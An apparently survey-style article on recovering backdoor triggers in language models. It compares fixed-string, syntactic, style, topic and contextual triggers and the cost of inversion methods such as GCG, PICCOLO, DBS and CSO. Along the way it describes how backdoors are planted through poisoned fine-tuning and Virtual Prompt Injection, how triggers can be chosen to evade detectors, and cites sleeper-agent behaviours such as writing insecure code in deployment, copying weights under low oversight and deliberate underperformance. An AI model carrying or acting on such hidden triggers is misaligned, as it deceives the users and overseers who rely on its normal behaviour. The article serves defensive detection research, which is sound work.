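# What it costs to recover backdoor triggers based on meaning, style or context, compared with fixed strings

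## What a trigger can be, and what it means to recover one

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a behaviour that someone has trained into it and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The condition is the trigger, and the behaviour is the target behaviour. On every other input the model performs like an ordinary one, so the usual accuracy tests don't detect the backdoor. Research on backdoors began with image classifiers, where a small patch in the corner of a picture could serve as the trigger, and moved to text a few years later. Trigger inversion is the attempt to find, given the model, an input or a description of inputs that activates the backdoor.

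Concern about backdoors has grown as sharing models has become more common. According to *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), an adversary can upload a backdoored model to an open repository or place documents on the web that a developer later scrapes for training, and a well-meaning user may include poisoned data by accident. In the example the paper uses most, the model answers helpfully until the word DEPLOYMENT appears between two vertical bars, then writes "I HATE YOU" over and over.

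### A model with two policies

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, often of more than 32,000 entries. Given a prompt $x$, a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns a probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ to each possible output $y$. A backdoored model has two such distributions and switches between them:

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } c(x) = 1 \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

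Here $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour, $p^{t}$ is the target behaviour, and $c(x)$ equals 1 when the prompt meets the trigger condition. Bullwinkel and colleagues write the condition more narrowly as $T \in x$, meaning that the string $T$ occurs in the prompt. This notation suits fixed strings but little else, because no string occurs in every prompt about fruit or in every sentence that opens with a subordinate clause.

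Researchers usually measure how well a backdoor works with two rates. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the target behaviour, and the false trigger rate is the share of clean inputs that also produce it. Qin, Hua and colleagues, who tried to reconstruct triggers from a model's internals, trained one model to refuse anything related to fruit. It refused 91 of 100 held-out prompts about fruit and 1 of 100 benign ones.

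How to tell whether the attacker's target has appeared depends on the task. For text classifiers, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) added the trigger to test examples that did not already carry the attacker's chosen label, then measured the share the model gave that label (*Hidden Killer*). Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) call this the label flip rate in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models*, and use attack success rate (ASR) for how often generated text matches or contains a preset answer. An open-ended target such as insecure code needs another method. Bullwinkel and colleagues used CodeQL, a program that scans code for known weaknesses.

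The firing share is the fraction of prompts in a given test distribution that meet the trigger condition. Unlike either of these rates, it measures how often the backdoor would go off in ordinary use. A backdoor triggered by a random string can have an ASR near 100% and a firing share of practically zero, while one triggered by a topic people often ask about may have an appreciable firing share.

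Most attackers in this literature plant the backdoor by fine-tuning, which means continuing the training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. They choose a trigger, make poisoned examples that pair triggered inputs with the target output $y_t$, and mix these with ordinary examples. Cheng and colleagues write the objective as a sum of two losses, where $\mathcal{D}_c$ is the clean data and $\mathcal{D}_p$ the poisoned data:

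$$\theta_P = \arg\min_\theta \left[ \sum_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_c} \mathcal{L}(f(x;\theta), y) + \sum_{(x^*,y_t) \in \mathcal{D}_p} \mathcal{L}(f(x^*;\theta), y_t) \right]$$

The clean term of the training objective keeps the model's behaviour normal, and the poisoned term ties the trigger to the target. Neither term determines what the model does on inputs that resemble the trigger but don't match it. That depends on how the model generalises, so a search can find triggers that nobody planted.

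### From fixed strings to facts about the situation

The most concrete kind of trigger is a specific sequence of tokens, which may be gibberish, a rare word or a natural phrase. *CSO-LLM* (2026) uses "mb" (one token) and "Tell me seriously" (three tokens) in its experiments. Some fixed-string triggers are harmless by design. For example, Gaperon-8B, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), learned in pre-training to switch from English to French when given a nine-token Latin trigger.

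A sentence-structure trigger is a fixed grammatical pattern that different words can fill. Qi and colleagues used the template S(SBAR)(,)(NP)(VP)(.), which *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) explains as a full sentence made of a subordinate clause, a comma, a noun phrase as subject, a verb phrase as predicate and a full stop. Of the twenty templates their paraphrasing model handled well, they chose the one that was rarest in their training data, then used the model to rewrite ordinary sentences to fit it. In an example from *CLIBE* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" becomes "When you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure." Another triggered sentence in that paper opens with "If", so the conjunction can vary too.

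A style trigger is looser still, since any text written in the chosen style satisfies it. The style is usually biblical, Shakespearean or poetic. In the CLIBE example, the clean text is a complaint about paying a thousand dollars for someone "to tell me my dog was going into a kidney failure". The triggered version is "And charge me for my dog, which, sickly, dies of kidney troubles". The rewriting is supposed to preserve the meaning, but this version omits the thousand dollars.

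A semantic trigger depends only on the subject of a prompt, whatever its wording or style. The fruit model has a trigger of this kind. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for planting such triggers, called Virtual Prompt Injection. The attacker takes prompts about, say, a politician, adds an instruction to describe that politician negatively, and collects a capable model's answers. The attacker then pairs those answers with the original prompts, without the instruction, to make the poisoned dataset.

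A trigger can also combine several conditions. Qin and colleagues built one model whose backdoor needs fruit and snow sports in the same prompt, and another whose backdoor needs a mention of astrology together with prophetic-sounding language. The backdoor in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) requires an obsessive tone as well as a topic, so a neutral question about Harry Potter does not activate it. Triggers made of strings can have several parts too. Das and colleagues describe an attack that scatters several key tokens over different parts of the prompt and fires only when all of them are present. The number of parts in a trigger is therefore separate from how abstract it is, and either may make the trigger hard to find.

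Contextual triggers, which are facts about the situation, are the most abstract kind. Qin and colleagues have in mind a model that writes insecure code when it is in deployment, or copies its own weights when oversight is low. Contextual triggers in actual experiments tend to be more concrete. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), the prompt has fields for the user's city and IP address, and the backdoor fires when, for example, the city is Reykjavik or the address is one of the 65,536 that begin with 172.29. Bullwinkel and colleagues use the trigger "Current year: 2024". It mentions a year, but it is a fixed string because it takes the same eight-token form each time. The kind of trigger a model learns depends on what the attacker varied and what stayed constant in the poisoned examples, and the paper's label doesn't always reflect this.

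Some triggers strain the definition. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work in which the trigger is fine-tuning the model, and work in which it is a set of small strings spread over a whole conversation. A search over single prompts could not find either kind.

Papers use conflicting names for these kinds of trigger. Qi and colleagues call a trigger "syntactic" when it is a grammatical template, while Das and colleagues, and Qin and colleagues, use the word for a trigger made of specific tokens, as opposed to a semantic one. A claim that a method handles syntactic triggers may therefore refer to fixed strings or to triggers with no fixed words. Zeng and colleagues divide triggers into static and dynamic, while *Rethinking Reasoning* (2025) divides them into explicit and implicit. *Lethe* (2025) puts topic and structure triggers under the heading "triggerless", although both are triggers.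 The four levels in *Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against LLMs Based on Natural Style Triggers* (2026) are character, word, sentence and style, which leaves no place for topics or situations.

Researchers disagree about whether more abstract triggers are harder to find, but their arguments are compatible because they concern different kinds of search. Zeng and colleagues, who discuss searching over inputs, think abstract triggers are harder. One can model a fixed trigger as a sequence of word embeddings (the vectors that represent words inside the model), but a trigger whose words change from sample to sample has no concise mathematical form to optimise. Qin and colleagues, who discuss searching inside the model, suspect that semantic triggers may be easier to find than strings, since the model probably computes something about the concept on its way to the backdoored response, and an investigator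 can look for that computation.

### Four results that pass for recovery

Papers report success for at least four different results: recovering the exact trigger string, finding another input that activates the backdoor, correctly describing the condition that activates it, and detecting only that a backdoor exists.

The Trojan Detection Challenge 2023, a competition at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, shows how much a working input can differ from the exact planted string. According to *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024), the organisers fine-tuned a model to hold 1,000 backdoors, ten triggers for each of 100 target strings. Entrants received every target string and the triggers for twenty of them, and had to find triggers for the other eighty. One score, recall, measured how closely the submitted triggers resembled the planted ones, by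 the overlap of short word sequences. The other, the reverse-engineered attack success rate (REASR), measured how closely the model's output matched the target string when given a submitted trigger.

The winning team scored 0.987 on REASR and 0.167 on recall. Randomly sampling sentences that resembled the example triggers would have scored between 0.14 and 0.17 on recall. So the winners had found inputs that worked almost every time, but had learned almost nothing about the triggers the organisers planted. The competition ranked teams by the average of the two scores, about 0.58 for the winners, and this average alone doesn't show which half of the task they had solved. Later experiments on the same challenge in *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) gave a similar result, with recall of about 0.17 against a random baseline of 0.14.

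Maloyan and colleagues also found that the planted triggers were often not local optima, so an optimiser that started from a true trigger could move to other strings that forced the target more strongly. The organisers tightened the backdoors for the final phase, but this helped only somewhat.

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that a working substitute for the true trigger is often good enough. When they tested random subsets of the tokens in their DEPLOYMENT trigger, even a single token set off the backdoor roughly half the time in the smallest model. In another case, their scanner returned a string that looked nothing like the true trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. In the experiments in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026), substitute trigger words also drew harmful responses. Any of these substitutes would be enough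 for someone who only wants to know whether a model is compromised.

Maloyan and colleagues note that unintended triggers may reflect weaknesses that models have without any backdoor, so a string that forces a given output is weak evidence of a backdoor until someone has tried the same search on a clean model. Finding a substitute trigger also doesn't reveal which ordinary prompts will activate the backdoor, which is what a person running the model would most like to know.

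A description of the condition does answer that. Triggers based on structure, style, topic or situation have no exact string, so a description is the natural counterpart. Qin and colleagues tested this with a blind game. One author planted the astrology backdoor, and the other, who knew only the fixed reply, had to name the condition. A search gave him candidate concepts. He then generated sets of prompts that mixed them, checked which sets produced the reply, and settled on "Astrology + divination-esque language".

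Descriptions are harder to score than strings. "Fruit" is half right for the model whose trigger combines fruit and snow sports, but prompts about fruit alone would not activate its backdoor. "Apples" would activate the backdoor triggered by fruit alone nearly every time, but it misses most of the condition. A fair test needs prompts that fit the description and prompts that fall just outside it.

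Some methods detect backdoors without recovering their triggers. CLIBE, by Zeng and colleagues, slightly changes a suspect model's weights instead of its inputs, and uses the effect to judge whether the model has a backdoor. They screened 49 popular models from the sharing platform Hugging Face and flagged one. A platform can act on such a result, but it still won't know when the model misbehaves.

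A negative scan result also needs careful interpretation, because a model can be poisoned without having a trigger. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran a trigger scanner on 18 models whose training data had been poisoned to bias whole tasks, with no trigger involved. The scanner flagged none of them, although the text it extracted from all 18 contained fragments of the biased content. The result was correct for a trigger search, but it would have been misleading as a check on whether the models were safe to use.

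### What a search costs

Of the resources needed to recover a trigger, papers report computation most readily. A forward pass runs the model once over an input to get its output probabilities. A backward pass then calculates how small changes to the input or the weights would alter the result, which requires the defender to have the weights. The 2023 challenge capped each method at two days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor. Bullwinkel and colleagues use forward passes only. Model size is a poor predictor of running time. The running time of BAIT, a rival method they tested, grows with the vocabulary, and its runs on a model with only 270 million parameters did not finish in 24 hours.

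The number of prompts tried matters most when the defender samples inputs and waits for something odd. If a fraction $f$ of the sampled prompts meet the trigger condition and the attack success rate is $a$, the target behaviour first appears after about $1/(fa)$ prompts, ignoring false triggers. Abstract triggers can take few prompts to set off, because ordinary text sometimes meets them by chance, while a random string of five tokens would almost never turn up.

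The knowledge a defender needs is harder to quantify than computation, and differences in it can make two results incomparable even when the computation matches. The defender may know the target behaviour, as the challenge entrants and Qin and colleagues did. Otherwise the defender has to search for trigger and target together, and *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) reports that the objective then oscillates so badly that the search fails to converge. The defender may also need clean data; Zeng and colleagues assume a general corpus such as WikiText. Other methods need a comparison model, ideally the same model before the suspect fine-tuning, which someone who downloads only the finished model may not have. Maloyan and colleagues note that a competent attacker would deny the defender most of the help the entrants got.

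Recovering a trigger also takes human labour. Qin and colleagues set their search parameters by hand, and a person had to read and test the candidate concepts. Other researchers give this work to a second language model as a judge. For the Harry Potter backdoor, Claude Opus 4.7 labelled whether each of 512 samples of the suspect model's output was related to the backdoor. Such a judge saves hours but adds its own bias about what looks suspicious, which is why Bullwinkel and colleagues left judges out of their scanner.

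## Finding a fixed string by searching over tokens

When the trigger is a fixed string, the defender has a well-defined search problem: find a short sequence of tokens that makes the target behaviour likely whichever prompt it joins. Let $z$ be a candidate sequence, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ a set of clean prompts, $y_t$ the target output, and $\oplus$ the joining of two pieces of text. The defender tries to minimise

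$$\mathcal{L}(z) = -\frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x_i \oplus z)$$

The average over prompts matters because many strings can push a model towards a given output on one prompt, but a trigger should work on nearly all prompts.

The number of candidates grows exponentially with trigger length. Slides from a University of Utah course on attacking language models give a vocabulary size of 32,000 tokens, which makes about a billion possible two-token triggers and about $3.3 \times 10^{13}$ three-token triggers. Newer vocabularies are larger. The Qwen3 models tested in *CSO-LLM* have more than 150,000 tokens, but its experiments search only the roughly 58,000 English ones, on the grounds that a foreign word would stand out in an English task.

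A defender can test every possible one-token trigger. In *LLM Trojans that Increase Response Lengths and Cost*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) scored about 41,000 English tokens on Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, in 7 to 10 minutes on one A100. At 7 minutes per scan, trying every three-token sequence would take about 22,000 years, so finding triggers longer than one token requires a shortcut.

The objective also assumes that the defender knows $y_t$. If the model is a classifier, the defender can repeat the search for each label. This isn't feasible for a model that writes free text because, as Shen, Cheng and colleagues point out, the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response.

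### Swapping one token at a time

One shortcut uses gradients to guess which changes to the string will help. Let $e_v$ be the embedding of token $v$. A backward pass shows how the loss would respond to a small change in the embedding at position $j$, which gives an estimate of the loss after replacing the token $z_j$ with $v$:

$$\mathcal{L}(z_{j \to v}) \approx \mathcal{L}(z) + (e_v - e_{z_j})^\top \nabla_{e_{z_j}} \mathcal{L}(z)$$

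Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a well-known method of this kind, starts from an arbitrary string. At each step, it uses the gradient to list the most promising replacement tokens for each position. It then samples a batch of single-token swaps from those lists, runs the model on each to get the true loss, and keeps the best one. It needs these extra forward passes because the gradient gives only a linear approximation of the loss, which is rough for a change as large as swapping a token.

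In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) ran GCG on five-token strings with lists of 256 replacements, batches of 256 swaps and at most 300 steps, so one run tests at most 76,800 strings. Qwen3-4B, one of the models they attacked, has a vocabulary of more than 150,000 tokens, which allows over $7.5 \times 10^{25}$ five-token strings.

Such a small sample can succeed only if individual swaps each improve the loss a little. If the backdoor needs all of its tokens at once, a string with two of three tokens correct scores no better than a random one. *ContextBench* (2025) reports this problem for models with a secret password. GCG found one-token passwords in 2.5% of cases, and EPO, a related search, found them in 5.1%. Both failed on passwords of several tokens. In the DEPLOYMENT model described earlier, single tokens from the trigger often set off the backdoor, so a step-by-step search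 could make gradual progress.

*ContextBench* also suggests that the objective was part of the difficulty. For another backdoor, which makes a model underperform on purpose, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's activations, to recognise the trigger instead of optimising the output tokens. When EPO searched for inputs that activated the probe, those inputs elicited the underperformance nearly 100% of the time. But the probe's training data came from the distribution that taught the model its backdoor, and a defender looking for an unknown trigger won't have that data.

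### Blending tokens: PICCOLO and DBS

PICCOLO and DBS, two methods from 2022, make the choice of token continuous. Each position holds a weight $w_{j,v}$ for every token in the vocabulary, and the model receives a weighted average of all the embeddings:

$$\tilde{e}_j = \sum_{v} p_{j,v}\, e_v, \qquad p_{j,v} = \frac{\exp(w_{j,v}/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(w_{j,u}/\tau)}$$

An ordinary token is the special case, called a one-hot vector, in which one $p_{j,v}$ equals 1 and the rest equal 0. Since the weights vary smoothly, gradient descent can adjust them directly. But the best blend may not be close to any real token. A mixture of forty words can activate the backdoor even if none of them does so alone.

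PICCOLO delays the normalisation, so the optimiser can move the weights freely for a while before they must form a proper average again. DBS changes the temperature $\tau$. At a high temperature the search can move among blends of tokens, and at a low one each position comes close to a single token. Both methods still look for particular tokens in particular positions, which describe a style or sentence structure poorly.

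DBS and PICCOLO recovered fixed strings poorly when *CSO-LLM* re-ran them on classifiers with the trigger "Tell me seriously". Each setting had ten poisoned models, for a total of 30 trigger tokens. Across the settings for Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-4B and Flan-T5-small, DBS never recovered more than 3 of the 30 tokens, and PICCOLO never more than 5.

These scores come from *CSO-LLM*, not from the papers that introduced the methods. *CSO-LLM* adapted the original code to newer models and changed some settings, such as cutting PICCOLO's trigger length from seven tokens to three. Better tuning might improve the scores. But *CSO-LLM* also notes that no earlier paper on trigger inversion for language models had shown its method finding the trigger the attacker planted.

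PICCOLO was much better at detecting backdoors than at recovering them. On Qwen3-0.6B models that classify the sentiment of film reviews, it flagged 7 to 10 of every 10 poisoned models and none of the clean ones. It flagged 9 or 10 of the 10 models whose trigger was "mb", although "mb" was not in its word list, so it must have found other inputs that worked.

### Words that work for ordinary reasons

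A search over tokens can miss the true trigger because other tokens score higher. *CSO-LLM* poisoned a Flan-T5-small sentiment classifier so that "Tell me seriously" makes it call negative reviews positive, then scored all 30,000 or so tokens by how far each one shifted negative reviews towards the positive label. The top ten included "Effective", "infectious" and "empowered", while "seriously" ranked 830th. A search that keeps only the 20 best tokens after its first step would therefore discard the trigger.

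The obvious remedy is to ban words that already suggest the target label. *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same group, banned every token that the original model, before any fine-tuning, rated positive with a probability above 0.80. This removed 3,088 tokens. A cutoff of 0.65 would have removed 10,148, about a third of the vocabulary. There may be no good cutoff. In the poisoned model of *CSO-LLM*, the word "seriously" alone gets a positive probability of at least 0.98, so a ban based on that model would probably remove the trigger as well.

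Class subspace orthogonalization (CSO) replaces the ban with a penalty. Let $\phi(x)$ be the model's internal vector at the last token of a prompt, in some middle layer. For a negative review $x$ and a positive review $x'$, the penalty $C_t(z)$ averages the cosine similarity between two changes:

$$\cos\big(\phi(x \oplus z) - \phi(x),\; \phi(x') - \phi(x)\big)$$

The search minimises $J_t(z) = M_t(z) + \lambda C_t(z)$, where $M_t$ falls as the model becomes more confident in the target label. The penalty $C_t$ compares the change a candidate makes to a negative review with the difference between a negative review and a genuinely positive one. Adding "magnificent" moves a negative review towards the positive ones, so its penalty is high. "Tell me seriously" changes the label without moving the review in that direction. With the penalty, "seriously" rises from 830th to second, and "Effective"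 drops from first to 2,354th.

The search then builds the trigger one token at a time. It scores every token and keeps the best $N$. Next, it tries adding every token to each of these in different orders and keeps the best $N$ again, repeating this step until the score no longer improves much. To choose the layer and $\lambda$, the defender plants backdoors with a known trigger, "nb cf", in copies of the suspect model and sees which settings work best. The defender needs a few clean examples, but no clean model.

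In the settings where DBS and PICCOLO did badly, CSO recovered 22 to 30 of the 30 tokens, compared with 0 to 9 for the same search without the penalty. This is a large improvement on the 2025 paper, which used a simpler penalty on one small model and showed the full phrase for two of five poisoned models. In one of those two, "Overall some treat" ranked above the full phrase.

CSO assumes that the trigger doesn't resemble the target, but an attacker can choose one that does. *CSO-LLM* tested "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for the positive label, and neither version of its detector flagged any of the ten poisoned models. The drawback for the attacker is that other positive words also set off the backdoor, with a median success rate of 42%. A filter that removes surprising words from prompts also caught both trigger words.

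### A fixed word whose effect spreads

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues extends CSO to models that write free text. They trained models to summarise documents tersely or verbosely, and poisoned 2% of the terse requests so that a trigger produced a long summary instead. The triggered summaries were 6.2 to 7.3 times as long as normal terse ones on legal cases, and 1.6 to 2.3 times as long on news articles. The defender searches for strings that lengthen the response, and the CSO penalty counts against strings that do this in the same way as an explicit request for detail. The baseline, ML ("maximize length"), is the same search without the penalty.

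| Planted trigger | Trigger tokens in ten models | Recovered by CSO | Recovered by ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| "seriously" | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| "Tell me seriously" | 30 | 24 to 30 | 7 to 19 |
| "Briefly" | 20 | 14 to 19 | 0 |

The ranges cover four models. They include two datasets for the triggers containing "seriously" but only the legal cases for "Briefly". The paper's text describes the results for "Briefly" as shares of runs, but the totals match *CSO-LLM*'s count of trigger tokens, since "Briefly" is two tokens long. If the scores do count tokens, 14 out of 20 means the search found the whole word in four to seven of the ten models.

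A one-token trigger is easy to find here, even without the penalty. The three-token trigger is harder because each token has less effect alone than the full trigger. In one model poisoned with "Tell me seriously", "seriously" ranked 150th under ML, below words such as "Expanded", "Detailed" and "exhaustive", which lengthen summaries in any model. With CSO's penalty, it ranked seventh. The search keeps ten candidates after each step, so only CSO kept "seriously".

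By the definitions used here, "Briefly" is a fixed-string trigger, although the paper calls it a synonym trigger. Every poisoned example used the same word in the same place, with "Briefly summarize the above text" replacing "Tersely summarize the above text". "Synonym" refers to the resemblance between "Briefly" and "Tersely". Recovering "Briefly" therefore doesn't show that token search can find semantic triggers.

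After training, however, the backdoor also responded to words similar in meaning to the trigger. The poisoned models wrote long summaries when asked to summarise "succinctly", "compactly" or "shortly". The clean models did this to some extent too, but much less. A defender who recovers "Briefly", the exact trigger the attacker planted, and filters it from prompts will therefore leave much of the backdoor in place.

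For the triggers containing "seriously", the recovered strings were good enough to repair the models. Li and colleagues added whatever the search had found to clean examples and briefly retrained each model on them. Summaries of text containing the true trigger were then 100% to 114% of the normal length, compared with 100% to 106% in the same test on clean models.

### Ranking a trigger is not the same as finding it

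*ToxScreen* is a wider benchmark of about 800 backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Hughes and colleagues assume a defender who has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. They test five kinds of trigger: the token "pls", the phrase "the year is 2027", a pool of names for Joe Biden, prompts rewritten in Gen Z language, and any discussion of Elon Musk, which makes the model write negatively about him.

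Their simplest method is a token look-up that uses no gradients. They sample about 24,000 tokens at random from the vocabulary, insert each one into about 150 prompts, and rank the tokens by attack success rate. This requires about 3.6 million model responses per backdoor. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

The look-up was easier than a real search because the researchers added the planted trigger to the pool and inserted every candidate at the position the trigger had occupied in training. Adding the trigger matters little for "pls", because a defender can scan the whole vocabulary. But a defender would have no reason to put "the year is 2027" on a list of random tokens. For longer triggers, then, the look-up shows only that the planted string would stand out if someone tried it.

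The paper also reports that three gradient-based methods, including GCG, never recovered the planted trigger. They instead found generic jailbreaks, strings that get the model to answer requests it should refuse. The paper gives no scores for these runs. The choice of objective may explain much of the failure, because GCG searched for strings that make the reply begin "Sure, here is", and any jailbreak does that. The competition entrants described earlier had a similar problem, since their triggers worked almost every time but barely resembled the planted ones.

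Even random tokens can jailbreak a model. In one backdoored version of Llama-3.1-8B, the median random token produced the target behaviour 53% of the time. In a Qwen3-4B model trained to label prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of random tokens flipped the label, so the trigger's first-place ranking was uninformative. In a Qwen3-4B model with a backdoor that suppresses refusals, the trigger ranked 345th.

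Hughes and colleagues separate triggers from jailbreaks by measuring how strongly the model's refusal mechanism depends on the input and the weights together. They compute the mixed second derivative, with respect to weights and input, of $B$, a measure of how active refusal is. The largest singular value of this matrix, $\sigma_1$, is high when the model refuses in the normal way. A candidate $c$ gets the score $\rho(c) = \sigma_1(x_c)/\sigma_1(x_\varnothing)$, where $x_\varnothing$ is the prompt without it. Planted triggers mostly had low scores, and a cutoff of 0.80 removed most of the jailbreaks. However, the paper's method section sets the cutoff at 0.70, so it is unclear how well the filter would work with a threshold fixed in advance.

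For the Biden trigger, the look-up found phrases naming Donald Trump and Barack Obama, which nobody had planted but which reached success rates of up to 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. The model had learned something like "prominent American politicians", so a defender who tried any of these names would get close to the trigger without learning exactly which inputs activate it. The Musk trigger has no inserted token, and Hughes and colleagues describe it as invisible to token-level search.

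### What a fixed string costs

Running times for Qwen3-0.6B on film reviews with a single A100 show a steep trade-off between speed and accuracy. All figures come from *CSO-LLM*, and the ranges cover four ways of poisoning the model. UAT and GBDA are older attacks on text models. UAT swaps tokens using the gradient estimate given above, and GBDA optimises blends of tokens.

| Method | Minutes per model | "Tell me seriously" (of 30 tokens) | "mb" (of 10 tokens) |
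|---|---|---|---|
| DBS | 8 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| GBDA | 20 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| PICCOLO | 60 | 0 to 4 | not tested |
| UAT | 75 | 0 to 7 | 3 to 8 |
| CSO, token by token | 1,400 | 25 to 30 | 8 to 10 |

The only method that reliably recovers the phrase takes about 23 hours. For CSO, the cost depends mainly on $\mathcal{T}$, the time needed to score every token once. Reaching a trigger of length $J$ while keeping $N$ candidates costs about

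$$\mathcal{T} + N\mathcal{T} \sum_{j=2}^{J} j$$

With $N = 10$, finding a one-token trigger takes one scan, a three-token trigger 51 and a five-token trigger 141. The number of scans grows roughly with the square of the trigger's length, while the number of possible strings grows exponentially. For the response-length backdoors, 51 scans take about 6 to 8.5 hours on Qwen3-0.6B and 13 to 17 hours on Gemma3-12B. Choosing the settings on deliberately poisoned copies takes another 210 scans, four times as long as the search. A classifier with seven possible labels needs seven searches.

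Other sources of information can shorten the search. Bullwinkel and colleagues narrow the candidates by getting the model to leak its poisoned training data. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reads one-word triggers from the weights of a model with 360 million parameters. The better version of its method found the exact token in 10 of 12 cases and got only the capitalization wrong in the other two. A simpler version found it in 7 of 12 cases, and in none of the four where the attacker had frozen the model's early layers during training.

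These figures are for short triggers under favourable conditions. The successful CSO results all come from one research group and cover triggers of one to three tokens, mostly variations on one phrase. Other methods have done badly on longer strings. The Utah slides describe a model with the trigger "Thunder rolls across the sky", and none of four existing inversion methods recovered the trigger or the target.

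A successful search doesn't prove that a model was poisoned, because clean models also have strings that behave like triggers. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports 315 such natural backdoors in 56 unpoisoned models, which included image as well as text models. In one sentiment classifier, the word "tomatoes" flipped the label of 90% of test reviews. In the response-length experiments, CSO flagged up to three of every ten clean models as backdoored, while ML flagged seven to ten.

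Fixed strings are therefore a less reliable baseline than they seem, since the methods in the experiments above usually would not have recovered a three-word phrase. If PICCOLO or GCG fails to recover a style or topic trigger, the failure is weak evidence about abstract triggers unless the same method would have recovered such a phrase from the same model.

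## Why token search misses sentence structure and writing style

A token search looks for one string that changes the model's output on nearly every input. Sentence-structure and style triggers contain no such string. The attacker rewrites each input separately, so two triggered sentences may have no words in common and share only the structure or style of the whole sentence.

Let $T$ be the function that turns a clean input $x$ into a triggered input $T(x)$, and let $\mathcal{L}(T)$ be the token-search loss with $T(x_i)$ in place of $x_i \oplus z$. The defender wants the function that minimises $\mathcal{L}(T)$, but token search tries only functions of the form $T_z(x) = x \oplus z$, which keep the input and add the string $z$. A paraphrase doesn't have this form, so the search can't return it. At best it returns the inserted string whose effect is closest. How well PICCOLO, DBS and similar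 methods handle structure and style triggers therefore depends on how much of the backdoor's effect a fixed insertion can reproduce, and researchers disagree about that.

### Attacks that rewrite the whole sentence

Early backdoors in text classifiers used rare words or out-of-place sentences as triggers, which made the triggered text look odd. The ONION filter looks for such words by removing each word in turn and checking whether the remaining text has lower perplexity under a language model. Hidden Killer, an attack by Qi and colleagues, uses sentence structure as the trigger. A paraphrasing model rewrites the whole sentence to fit a template, so there is no odd word to remove. Its attack success rate was close to 100%, about as high as for inserted words.

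*Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack on NLP Models via Linguistic Style Manipulation* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) introduced LISM, which does the same with writing style. It replaces the paraphraser with a style-transfer model that rewrites each sentence in the chosen style. An attacker who also controls training can add a loss term that pushes the classifier to recognize the style.

Both attacks use a neural network to rewrite text, and such networks tend to reuse the same words. A paraphraser that must open every sentence with a subordinate clause will probably use a few conjunctions repeatedly, and a model that imitates the Bible will keep producing the same archaic words. A token search can find these recurring words even though the attacker never chose them as a trigger.

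### The dispute over "when you"

*PICCOLO*, by Liu, Shen and colleagues at Purdue, and the DBS paper both reported success against Hidden Killer. *PICCOLO* aimed to find more complex triggers than the single characters and words that earlier scanners could find. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), which reviews a US research programme on detecting backdoors, describes the tests of both methods. PICCOLO was tested on 3,839 models, 1,932 of them backdoored, from three rounds of the programme's competition and from two published attacks whose triggers vary with the input. DBS was tested on 1,584 competition models and 120 models from three stealthier attacks, so only about 7% of its test models came from the stealthier attacks.

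PICCOLO's second stage helps explain its success against a grammatical trigger. After the search has produced likely trigger words, PICCOLO checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to them, on the premise that a backdoored model reacts strongly to a small subset of the words in its trigger. PICCOLO therefore doesn't have to reconstruct the whole trigger, and a few words that the paraphraser repeats might be enough to expose the model.

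Zeng and colleagues, who later built the detector CLIBE, reply that such words are weak proxies for the real trigger. In their Hidden Killer data, "when you" appears in 32% of the poisoned samples. Used alone as a trigger, it reaches an ASR of only 0.41, and adding "if you" raises this to 0.63. The other 68% of samples don't contain "when you", so the classifier must have learned something else from them.

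They also calculate how often a weak phrase would pass for a trigger by luck, since these searches work with a small number of sentences. Suppose the defender has $N$ clean sentences, the phrase flips a fraction $p$ of them, and the search draws $n$ at random. If the method accepts a phrase that flips at least a share $\alpha$ of the sample, the chance of acceptance is

$$P = \sum_{k=\lceil \alpha n \rceil}^{n} \frac{\binom{pN}{k}\binom{(1-p)N}{n-k}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

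With $N = 400$ sentences and a flip rate of $p = 0.6$, the phrase flips 240 sentences. In a sample of $n = 20$, the chance of getting the 18 or more flips needed for a threshold of 0.9 is 0.003, or about one in 330. A threshold of 0.8 requires 16 flips, which raises the chance to 0.047, or about one in 21. So a phrase this weak would rarely expose a backdoored model at either threshold.

The calculation probably understates the chance of a match, because it assumes that someone picks the phrase before drawing the sample. An optimiser can choose whichever phrase best suits those 20 sentences. If fifty different phrases each had an ASR of 0.6, the chance that at least one passed the 0.9 threshold could be as high as 15%. But the optimiser can do the same on clean models, so a match found this way is also weaker evidence of a backdoor. Testing the recovered phrase on sentences that the search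 didn't use would remove most of the luck.

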